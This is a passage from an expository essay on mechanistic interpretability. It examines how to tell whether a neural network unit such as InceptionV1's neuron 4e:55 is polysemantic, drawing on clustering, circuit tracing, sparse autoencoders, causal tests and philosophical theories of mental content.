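The other two scores don't distinguish one content from several either. A neuron that responds to fur could have a cat cluster and a dog cluster that match the dataset's classes perfectly, which would raise Q. D doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both clearly show dog faces could score highly.

The scores are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated D for 200 neurons with a different text encoder, the new scores had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the originals. With 40 patches instead of 50, the ranking of neurons by PSI had a correlation of just 0.42 with the original ranking. A correlation that low makes the ranking a poor basis for deciding which individual neurons to split.

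### Swapping patches between clusters

Gupta and Kumar also experimented on ten neurons with high PSI scores. They replaced the patch of an image that activated a neuron most with a patch from the same cluster, a patch from the neuron's other cluster, or a patch from an unrelated neuron. The patch from the same cluster raised activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's usual range. The other two replacements lowered it significantly.

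They conclude that the clusters correspond to real features that the neuron detects. But the patch from the other cluster was also among the neuron's 50 strongest, and if the neuron responds to both kinds of patch, either kind should keep it active. The result fits better with a neuron whose response depends on whether a patch matches its surroundings. Pasting part of a car into a photograph of a cat could then lower the neuron's activation, even if it responds strongly to whole cars. Testing the neuron on complete images from each cluster, and then on patches against a plain background, would distinguish the two explanations.

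### Different concepts at different strengths

Range accounts divide up the unit's activation instead of its inputs, and assign a different concept to each range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* takes its concepts from the classes in a labelled dataset, such as world, sports, business and technology news. For each neuron and class, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the activations and assigns the class the range

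$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. The activations for each class were close to normal for nearly all neurons. Among the neurons that respond most strongly to a class, the distributions for different classes overlapped only partly. Among the weaker ones they overlapped heavily.

The researchers then tried to make models fail on one class without harming the others. They set the selected neurons to zero either always or only when the activation fell within the class's range. The table gives the change in accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, in percentage points, with 30% of the neurons selected.

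| Dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Range masking removed the target class as effectively as masking whole neurons, with less damage to other classes. It also did less harm to general text prediction. On the news task, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with range masking and to 12.8 with whole-neuron masking. In GPT-2, which the researchers had first trained on each task, the other encyclopedia topics lost 1.5 points instead of 15.4. These improvements are useful for someone who has to edit neurons directly.

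These results are weaker evidence that the ranges carry separate concepts. Zeroing a neuron only some of the time changes fewer activations, so it should do less damage even if the ranges mean nothing. A good control would zero the same number of activations without regard to class. If the ranges hardly overlapped, the other classes should have lost almost nothing, but in Llama they lost between 48 and 66 points.

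One would also expect different activation ranges for different classes if a neuron represented a single quantity that varies by degree. A thermometer's readings in January and July form two bell curves with little overlap, but it measures temperature in both months. One neuron in the study fires moderately on news about microprocessors and more strongly on technology stories with a business side, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. It might represent technology and business at different strengths, or a single quantity, such as how much a story concerns technology companies selling things.

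Other examples have the same ambiguity. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), images that weakly activate one feature show green surfaces and court markings, while those that strongly activate it show a tennis ball. Each of these features could represent a single content that is present to different degrees. A second latent in the text study is harder to explain this way. It responds most to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, perhaps because a shuttle had the same name.

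Inputs that change gradually can help tell these accounts apart. For the nuclear latent, one could write a series of sentences that move from atomic bombs to missiles, troops and trade disputes. A steady fall in activation would favour a single graded content. Two activation levels with nothing in between would favour the range account, though a single content with a sharp threshold could look similar.

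Weak activations are hard to interpret on either account. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that many tokens expressing a concept activated the direction built to detect it no more than unrelated tokens did. No single threshold separated tokens expressing joy from the rest. Only the highest activations reliably indicated the concept, so a label for a middle or low range needs testing on many random inputs from that range.

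### What a cluster count supports

A count of five or two means that a particular procedure could divide the unit's inputs, or descriptions of them, into that many groups. It does not estimate how many features the network stores. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that evidence about whether a latent is monosemantic depends on how finely one divides concepts ("dog" can count as one concept or as a hundred breeds), on the test data, and on the models that write and judge the labels.

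The instructions to the judge can also change the answer. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) asks a language model to look for a theme shared by a list of concepts, including an abstract theme not named in the list, before scoring how coherent the list is. This favors a single description more than measuring the distance between embeddings does. It can also favor one too much, since a capable model can find a theme in almost anything.

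Before relying on a count, a user can test the tool on units for which they already know the correct count. One test would use a unit that represents a single, well-tested concept across varied inputs. Another would pool the strongest inputs of two unrelated units as if they came from one. A tool that gives similar results for both can't help the user decide whether to redescribe a unit or split it. The user should also vary the number of clusters, the embedding model and the sample of inputs, and discard any division that disappears when these change.

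A result that suggests one concept needs the same caution, because the top examples can leave out other kinds of input that activate the unit. PRISM takes all 1,000 of its excerpts from the top 1% of activations, so a second kind of input that activates the unit less strongly may never appear.

Stable clusters are still useful as a list of cases that a new single description should cover, and researchers can use them to choose near misses and held-out inputs for testing it. They are not enough to establish polysemanticity under the stricter definition from Barez and colleagues, because they don't measure the unit's effect on the network's behaviour. For 4e:55, any tool that groups pictures by subject would return cats and cars, whether the network stores two features there or one that nobody has named.

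## Tracing the cases through the network

The network's weights are a better guide than subject matter to whether the cases in which a unit fires belong together. A researcher can trace each case upstream to the earlier units that made the unit fire and downstream to the later units that use its output.

### Grouping inputs by what drives the unit

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, studied neurons in the second-to-last layer of several ResNet image classifiers. For each neuron k, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly. They then calculated how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed to its activation:

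$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here Aᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron, and the derivative measures how much neuron k's activation rises when Aᵢ rises slightly. In a simple layer, the derivative for an active neuron is the weight between the two neurons, so a contribution is a weight times an activation. Each image gives a list of contributions, and k-means sorts these lists into clusters (two in the main experiments). Each cluster counts as a "virtual" neuron, though the network doesn't change. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose contributions are most similar to its own.

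This procedure separated one neuron's images into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and wild boars. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how visually similar the images in each cluster were. Clustering by contribution gave more distinct groups than clustering by the layer's own activations. It did almost as well as clustering by appearance with DINOv2, a separate vision model.

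Contributions work better than activations because they leave out most of what is irrelevant to the neuron. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two photographs of such a scene, one with an airplane and one with a boat, produce quite different activations across the layer, but neither object has much to do with why the neuron fires. For the same reason, this method should work better for high-low frequency detectors. The microphone and the hummingbird should activate the detector through the same earlier neurons, so they would probably end up in one cluster.

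### Subunits that add up to the original neuron

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn such clusters into working parts of the network:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and keep the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each region, multiply every earlier activation by its weight to get the contributions, then scale the list to a standard length so that only its pattern matters.
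3. Cluster the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups. It chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves out ambiguous points.
4. Create one subunit for each cluster and divide the neuron's incoming weights among them. If an earlier neuron contributes clearly more to some clusters than to others, their subunits get its whole weight. Otherwise all the subunits share it equally.
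5. Add the subunits together to recover the original neuron.

Suppose a cat-and-car neuron receives input from detectors for whiskers, wheels and round shiny things. Cat eyes and headlights both activate the detector for round shiny things.

| | Whiskers | Wheels | Round shiny things | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's weights | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Contributions, cat picture | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Contributions, car picture | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
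| Cat subunit's weights | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Car subunit's weights | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | |

On the cat picture, the cat subunit has a value of 4.5 and the car subunit 0.5, which add up to the original 5. The subunits' values add up to the neuron's value on any input, because their weights add up to the neuron's weights and DUNE divides the neuron's bias in a similar way. This value is the neuron's pre-activation, its total before the network applies a function such as ReLU, so replacing the neuron with its subunits doesn't change the network's output.

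Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with 11 alternatives, including the original neurons, on the final layer of DINOv2. The table includes two of the stronger SAEs. The C-Score measures how similar a unit's top images are to one another, and SIM@1 measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all test images. R² is the share of the variation in the original activations that each method reproduces.

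| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Classification accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

Three vision-language models also rated how coherent the units were. DUNE ranked second, behind Semi-NMF, an older method that reproduced only 57% of the variation. When Bağcı and colleagues reran DUNE on the same data, its subunits were 91.7% similar between runs, compared with 86.9% for the Archetypal SAE. This comparison favours DUNE somewhat, because the SAEs began from different random starting points and DUNE doesn't use one.

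The perfect R² is useful to anyone who wants to edit the network without damaging it, but it doesn't show that DUNE divided a neuron correctly. In the example, the total would still be 5 if DUNE gave the "cat" subunit the wheels and the "car" subunit the whiskers, or divided the weights at random. Evidence for a particular division has to come from how the subunits behave. Their higher C-Scores are only modest evidence, because sorting any varied set of images into more uniform groups tends to raise such a score.

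A steering experiment provides better evidence. Bağcı and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and found the subunits that contributed most to a "yes". They then suppressed those subunits while the model wrote a caption. At several rates of removing the target object, this kept more of the other objects in the captions than suppressing whole neurons or SAE latents did. This suggests that signals for different objects reach the neurons along routes that researchers can block separately.

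DUNE splits each neuron independently, though. If a network spreads "car" over 20 neurons, DUNE may produce 20 car subunits without identifying the one direction they share. Finding shared directions requires a method that analyses the whole layer, such as an SAE.

### One content can arrive by two routes

Both methods assume that distinct concepts reach a unit by distinct routes. They also rely on the converse, that distinct routes carry distinct concepts, which doesn't follow from the first assumption.

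The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 is a counterexample. Olah and colleagues traced its circuit through four layers. Over three of them, the left-facing and right-facing pathways mirror and inhibit each other, and the network then combines them. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The combined unit still responds to the rest of the head on the correct side of the snout in each case.

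PURE or DUNE would probably find two clusters here and split the unit into left-facing and right-facing dog heads. DUNE's subunits would sum exactly to the original unit, their top images would be more uniform than the original's, and suppressing one would change the network's response only to heads facing that way. The evidence for splitting the cat-and-car neuron might be no better. The subunits would correctly describe how the network builds the unit, but "dog head in any pose" would still be the right label for the unit itself.

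Comparing the routes can suggest whether a feature's cases belong together. The two dog-head pathways are mirror images, built from the same eyes, snouts and fur, which suggests that the network is handling two versions of one thing. Whisker and wheel detectors have no such symmetry. But the parts of a union don't have to be similar. The Spider-Man neuron in CLIP has a single subject, though it responds to photographs, drawings and the printed word "spider", which presumably reach it by very different routes.

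The assumption that different cases arrive through different neurons can also fail. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in layer 4c of InceptionV1 that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A neuron in 4e could therefore receive information about both cars and dogs through the same neurons, and tracing back only one layer could produce a single cluster. Tracing back two layers might separate the car and dog cases.

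The car and dog-head circuits have the same basic structure, in which separate detectors feed units that respond to more than one case. Olah and colleagues call the car circuit superposition and the dog-head circuit a union because of how later layers use these units, so a researcher has to examine those layers to tell the two apart. They think later layers can recover the dog feature from the mixed neurons as long as dogs and cars don't appear together. The dog-head unit combines its cases so that it responds regardless of pose.

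### Why one neuron cannot separate its cases

Most language models are transformers, and most of their neurons are in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Barez and colleagues write the output of a standard MLP block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each block reads and adds to, and σ is a function such as ReLU. One can rewrite the formula as a sum over neurons:

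$$\Delta \mathbf{h} = \mathbf{b}_2 + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{w}_i$$

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and **w**ᵢ is column i of W₂. Because **w**ᵢ is fixed after training, the neuron writes in the same direction whatever activated it. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on an academic citation and 3 on Korean text, it adds 3**w**ᵢ to the stream both times. If the activations differed in strength, the added vectors would differ in length but not in direction. The same applies to an image classifier, where a neuron outputs one number at each position in the image.

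Later units can separate the cases only with help from other sources, such as companion neurons in the same layer. Suppose each of three neurons responds to two kinds of picture:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | 1 + 2 − 3 | 1 + 3 − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three neurons are polysemantic, but a later unit that adds neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts neuron 3 responds only to cats. Another combination responds only to cars. But if every later unit used neuron 1 without the others, they would all respond to cats and cars alike, and "cat or car" would completely describe what neuron 1 provides to them.

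### Testing what later units do

The example suggests a test for a real unit:

1. Choose cat pictures and car pictures that activate the unit equally strongly.
2. Find the unit's main clients, which is Olah and colleagues' term for later neurons that rely on it.
3. Lower the unit's activation on each set of pictures and record which clients change.
4. Replace the activations of a few other neurons on a cat picture with their values on a car picture, and look for clients that switch from one case to the other.

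If the unit is a mixture, lowering it should weaken cat-related clients on cat pictures and car-related clients on car pictures. In the table, setting neuron 1 to zero reduces the cat total from 2 to 1 on a cat picture and the car total from 2 to 1 on a car picture. If the unit is a union, lowering it should weaken the same clients in both cases. For example, lowering the dog-head unit should make it harder for the network to recognise a dog whichever way the dog is facing.

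The intervention in step 3 is essential because a client's other inputs may make it respond differently to cats and cars, even if this unit contributes nothing to the difference. Step 4 then identifies the companions. Swapping the unit's own activation between the two cases would change nothing, because step 1 made it equal in both.

Olah and colleagues used downstream evidence of this kind for curve detectors, which feed into later features including detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. One description, "curve", explains all of these uses. Their argument about 4e:55 relies on generated images instead and doesn't establish how later layers use the neuron. Removing GPT-2's sense-selective neurons mainly harmed predictions for one sense of a word, which is closer to a complete downstream test.

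A lack of change is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one of them. A unit could therefore contribute to classifying cars even though removing it barely changes the classifications.

### Labels based on a unit's output

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label a unit by its effects. They test two methods on language models. VocabProj multiplies the direction that the unit writes by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The result shows which tokens the unit promotes or suppresses most, and an explainer model writes a label from them. TokenChange holds the unit at a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed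 most.

They tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they separately amplified the labelled unit and two random units while the model wrote text. A judge then chose which of the three sets of text matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

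Labels based on top activations did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74.0% for TokenChange. They did worse on the output test for one group of Gemma-2 latents, passing 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Combining both kinds of evidence generally produced the best labels.

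One unit in the study activates on competitive situations in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who had seen only the inputs might have listed trade disputes, auctions and arguments about culture as three cases. The output suggests one description that covers all three, which makes this a good example of redescription.

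A mixed unit should promote some tokens for each case. In the earlier table, raising neuron 1 alone raises both the cat total and the car total. Promoted tokens are weaker evidence than what we learn from following the clients. VocabProj measures only the unit's direct effect on the final scores, but a unit in an early layer may work mainly through later layers. TokenChange includes those indirect effects, but it raises the unit without the others that usually activate with it, which puts the network in an unusual state. In both methods, the explainer writes one description for the whole set of tokens, so a vague label could hide a mixture.

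### What the causal definition leaves open

Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition of polysemanticity, a concept counts only if changing the neuron affects the related behaviour. If 4e:55 had no effect on later layers when it fired on a car, it would not be polysemantic by this definition, even if half its top images were cars.

But the definition starts from "two distinct concepts" without a rule for deciding when there are two. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts. "Dog head" fits this description, but so do "left-facing dog head" and "right-facing dog head". Lowering the dog-head unit should affect the network's behaviour on both, so under a literal reading that unit would be polysemantic too. Philosophers have long asked what determines whether a unit has one content or two.

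### The disjunction problem

On a simple causal theory, a mental state means "horse" because horses cause it. A cow seen on a dark night may cause the same state. We want to say that the person has mistaken the cow for a horse, but if the state means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow", and the person hasn't made a mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, it still has no commonly accepted solution.

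Neuron 4e:55 could likewise mean "cat" and misfire on cars, mean "cat or car", or contribute to separate representations of cats and cars. A list label corresponds to the second option, and it fits the neuron so well because everything that activates the neuron counts as correct.

One proposed solution is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good lighting. That may rule out cows on dark nights, but not cars in clear photographs, which activate 4e:55 under normal conditions.

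Fodor's own solution was to ask whether one cause depends on another. Cows cause the "horse" state only because horses do, but horses would still cause it if cows didn't. Upstream tracing lets researchers apply this test to a neuron. In the invented example, removing the weight from the whisker detector would stop most of the response to cats but leave the response to cars intact. Removing the weight from the wheel detector would do the reverse. Neither response depends on the other, so there is no reason to treat the response to cars as an error. However, the test doesn't decide whether the neuron has one disjunctive content or two contents, and the dog-head unit would give the same result.

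### Looking at how the system uses a signal

The philosopher Ruth Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer and bases the signal's content on the consumer's behaviour. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* explains the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run up trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The first call means "leopard" because running up a tree is the appropriate response to a leopard, and the other two mean "eagle" and "snake" for similar reasons.

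In a neural network, the later layers are the consumers. InceptionV1 has to classify cats and cars differently, so hardly any final response is appropriate to both. If later layers use 4e:55 to detect both, they must combine it with other neurons. The signals for "cat" and "car" are then patterns across several neurons, which favours decomposition. This argument doesn't apply to the dog-head unit, because the same response, treating the picture as a dog, is appropriate whichever way the head is facing.

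For Millikan, a signal's content also depends on the past uses that explain why the system kept it. In the case of 4e:55, training takes the place of natural selection, and the question is whether responding to cars ever helped. If the neuron improved the classification of both cats and cars, both uses count toward its content. If it helped only with cats, and training left the response to cars in place because it did no harm, the neuron means "cat" and its responses to cars are errors after all. A researcher could investigate this by removing the neuron from copies of the network saved at different stages of training and measuring the effect on each class.

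Whether training is an acceptable substitute for evolution is disputed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses this using Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. A theory that bases content only on evolutionary history implies that neither Swampman's thoughts nor a language model's states have content.

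Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's theory, on which learning and feedback can also give internal states their functions. Swampman's states would gain content as he learned from his successes and failures, and a network's states can gain it in training. They emphasise that content depends on what the rest of the system does with a state, as well as on what causes it. They think mechanistic interpretability could help identify which parts of a network carry which contents. On Shea's view, what neuron 4e:55 represents depends on how it helps the network succeed. If it helps with cats as part of one combination of neurons and with cars as part of another, it is part of two representations.

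Consumer-based theories have a similar problem. A toad's visual state helps it catch flies, but it is unclear whether the state represents flies, food or small dark moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many attempts to solve this problem is convincing. For a neuron, the theory may not settle whether the content is "cat", "cat face" or "whiskers and fur". The theory can still help in choosing a repair, because all three differ from "car", and researchers can check whether later layers separate them from cars.

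### Is the label partly a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that content belongs in the scientific explanation at all. Heemskerk (2025) sets out her argument and replies to it in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*. For Egan, the real theory of a brain state consists of the mathematical function it computes, the mechanism that computes it, and what it reliably varies with. Calling the state a representation of a face, rather than of a face-like shape or two dots above a curved line, is a gloss that helps readers connect the theory with what interests them.

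On Egan's view, the weights, the activations and the effects on later layers are all there is to discover about 4e:55. "Cat detector with false alarms" might be the best gloss for someone building a cat alarm, and "cats or cars" for someone cataloguing neurons, but neither would be the neuron's true content. The choice between redescription and decomposition still isn't arbitrary, because decomposition includes claims about the mechanism. Whether later layers use companion neurons to separate cats from cars is a matter of fact on this view too.

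Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards but argues that content can meet them. Heemskerk's main example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face-recognition cells in macaques. They described each face with 25 measurements of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture. They found that two kinds of cell both compute a weighted sum of these measurements, but one mainly encodes shape and the other appearance. Heemskerk concludes that the researchers told the cells apart by content, because the type of calculation was the same.

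This argument is weaker for artificial networks. Two neurons in a layer also carry out the same type of calculation, but researchers can read their different weights directly and tell them apart without mentioning content. In reply to a similar objection, Heemskerk says that the numbers explain face recognition only if we know which facial features they correspond to. That seems right for artificial networks as well. The weights of 4e:55 don't explain why InceptionV1 recognises cats until someone connects them to whiskers and fur.

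Heemskerk more usefully suggests that the system limits what a state can represent. Earlier parts must be able to detect the content, and later parts must be able to decode it. The standard example is "grue", a made-up property that applies to green things seen before 2040 and blue things seen afterwards. Every green thing seen so far is also grue, so a cell that fires on green could in principle represent grue. But detecting grue would take a green detector, a blue detector and a clock, so a system without a clock cannot represent it.

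"Cat or car" is an odd combination of this kind, but the upstream limit doesn't rule it out, because a network with separate cat and car detectors that feed one neuron can detect the combination. The downstream limit is more informative. Later layers can't distinguish cats from cars using 4e:55 alone, so the neuron's content on its own can be no more specific than "cat or car". If later layers decode the difference from a pattern that includes 4e:55, then that pattern sometimes represents cats and at other times cars.

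This limit also affects how much a researcher can conclude from a network's activations. Heemskerk cites neuroscientists who warn that an experimenter may decode more from brain activity than the brain does. Likewise, a classifier trained on a layer's activations might separate cats from cars perfectly even if the network never uses that information.

None of these philosophers discusses 4e:55, so the verdicts below come from applying their theories to it.

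| Account | What decides the content | Verdict on 4e:55 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever activates the neuron | "Cat or car" | List label |
| Fodor | Causes that don't depend on other causes | Cars are not errors if their route is independent | Rules out "cat" as the whole label |
| Millikan | The past uses that explain why training kept the neuron | Both cats and cars if both uses helped, otherwise "cat" with errors | Decomposition, or keeping "cat" |
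| Shea | The neuron's part in the network's learned successes | Part of two representations if later layers separate the cases | Decomposition |
| Egan | Partly the researcher's purposes | Nothing to discover beyond the computation | Whichever label suits the purpose, given the mechanism |
| Heemskerk | What earlier layers can detect and later layers can decode | "Cat or car" for the neuron alone, "cat" or "car" for the wider pattern | Decomposition, if later layers decode the pattern |

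The accounts differ on what content is, but under most of them the choice of repair depends on the same experiment. A researcher changes the neuron and observes how later layers respond to each case.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. By that standard, it is right to split the dog-head unit into left-facing and right-facing routes when explaining how the network builds it, but to keep it whole when explaining how the network recognises dogs. A split can still fail for its purpose, as it would if someone split 4e:55 to suppress cats and the network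 then also failed on cars.

### Groupings without a human word

The lack of a word that covers all of a unit's cases is weak evidence that the unit is polysemantic, though people often call units polysemantic for this reason. Barez and colleagues say that a concept need not have a natural human description. In the macaque study, the measurement that accounted for most of the variation in face shape combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. English has no word for this combination, but it is a single quantity that a cell can respond to.

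Vocabulary also varies between languages. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, so a Russian speaker might list two colours for the same unit that an English speaker would label "blue". The number of words needed to label a unit therefore doesn't prove how many concepts it represents. A single word can cover two concepts, as "bank" does.

The high-low frequency detectors had no established name either, and Olah and colleagues hadn't anticipated them. The new category passed the tests on artificial patterns. It also explained what the detectors were for, since later parts of the network seem to use them to find object boundaries.

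If 4e:55 has a single content that nobody has named, later units should respond to the neuron in the same way on cats and on cars, without using companion neurons to separate them. Researchers can test this before they have a name for the content. To look for other inputs that share the content, they could generate images that activate the neuron strongly while penalising any resemblance to cats or cars. If no such images exist and later units separate the two cases, the neuron needs decomposition rather than a new name.

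## Decomposing the unit with a learned dictionary and checking the pieces

If later units separate a neuron's cases with the help of other neurons, a researcher next has to find the directions those later units use. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidate directions, but it can also split a unit that didn't need splitting, so the researcher has to test the pieces as carefully as the original label.

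### Three features in two dimensions

Imagine a layer of two neurons that stores three features. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions point 120° apart in the plane, so the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the layer's activation is **h** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃. A later unit can read the first feature by taking the dot product with **d**₁ and turning negative totals into zero:

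$$r_1 = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{d}_1 \cdot \mathbf{h}) = \text{ReLU}(f_1 - 0.5f_2 - 0.5f_3)$$

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Total before the threshold | Reader for feature 1 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 alone, or 3 alone | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reader is exact when only one feature is active. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it gives half the right value. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so the layer looks as if no features were active.

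Sparsity makes this tolerable. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs. Giving two features a neuron each and dropping the third would instead cause an error whenever the third appears, which is on 1% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active together on half of all inputs, and sharing neurons would work much less well.

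The threshold also matters. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but a linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. They therefore define superposition as the case where feature directions overlap and one decoder of a stated type can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

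If the first neuron lies along **d**₁, it computes f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, and the second computes about 0.87(f₂ − f₃). These neurons can have negative activations. Both depend on more than one feature. A rotation could fix this if there were no superposition, but here it can't, because three directions can't line up with two axes. A dictionary with three entries can describe the layer correctly, and this justifies decomposing a neuron with an SAE.

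Overlapping directions can also result from too little training. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained small networks to store 20 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features seemed to be in superposition when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and 82% when each was absent from 99%. Bal doubted this result and increased training to 8,000 steps, after which every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly, and its unfinished solution had looked like superposition.

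Anyone who diagnoses superposition from overlap in a small model, or in an early checkpoint of a large one, should train for longer and measure again. Overlap that would disappear with more training would be especially easy to mistake for superposition in rare features, because the theory predicts that rare features share dimensions.

### Finding the latents behind one neuron

An SAE rebuilds a whole layer, but one can read off what it implies for a single neuron. Taking only the neuron's own coordinate, k, from the SAE formula gives

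$$x_k = b_k + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,d_{i,k} + e_k$$

Here x_k is the neuron's activation, d_{i,k} is the neuron's entry in the direction of latent i, and e_k is the SAE's reconstruction error for that neuron. Each latent's contribution is its activation times that entry. The table applies this to an invented neuron with an activation of 6 on both a cat picture and a car picture.

| Source | Entry for this neuron | Contribution, cat picture | Contribution, car picture |
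|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat head" latent | 0.5 | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 0 |
| "Car front" latent | 0.4 | 0 | 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 |
| "Outdoor light" latent | 0.1 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Bias | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error | | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A different latent accounts for most of the activation in each case, as expected if the neuron is a mixture. A real analysis would average the contributions over many inputs from each case. It would also include inputs on which the neuron is inactive, since some latents have negative entries that lower its activation.

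The contributions and the error term always add up to the total, because the error term absorbs any difference. As with DUNE's subunits, this is no evidence that the division is right. The error has to be small for this neuron, which a low average error over the layer doesn't guarantee. If it is large, the dictionary has missed whatever drives the neuron. If dozens of latents each contribute a little, their sum may be accurate without explaining much. If the same latent contributes in both kinds of case, this suggests either that the neuron represents one thing or that the dictionary is too small to separate two.

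A search of a large dictionary for latents that match the known cases can also find many that match by chance. Among 32,768 latents, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would pass about 328 this way. To limit these false matches, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives each latent a synthetic control that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link to the labels. A latent is accepted only if it scores higher than its control by a margin set to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level.

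Enkhbayar set that level at 10% and tested which of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, help predict the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. The method selected 129 latents, of which about 13 could be false. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent that misses a strict cut-off may still carry signal. Selection shows only that a latent helps predict sentiment, so the method is a sensible filter before causal tests but can't replace them.

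### Predictions and causal tests

Each latent's label needs testing on held-out inputs and near misses, just as a neuron's label does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) add that the label shouldn't fit similar latents equally well.

A decomposition should also predict the original neuron's behaviour better than the labels it replaces. "Cats or cars" already predicts that the invented neuron will fire on new cats and new cars, so correct predictions for those images don't favour the decomposition. A photograph of a cat sitting on a car is a better test. The list label implies only that the neuron will fire, but the two latents imply an activation of about 10, because their contributions add.

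To test the cat latent causally, a researcher can subtract its term from the layer's real activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain why this edit should leave the SAE's error in place. If the researcher instead feeds the network the SAE's edited reconstruction, both the error and the cat term are removed, and either loss could have caused a change in the output. To test specificity, the picture should contain both a cat and a car, because the cat latent is inactive on a picture of a car alone and the edit does nothing. Subtracting the cat term should make the network worse at recognising the cat but not the car, and subtracting a random vector of the same length should not have the same effect.

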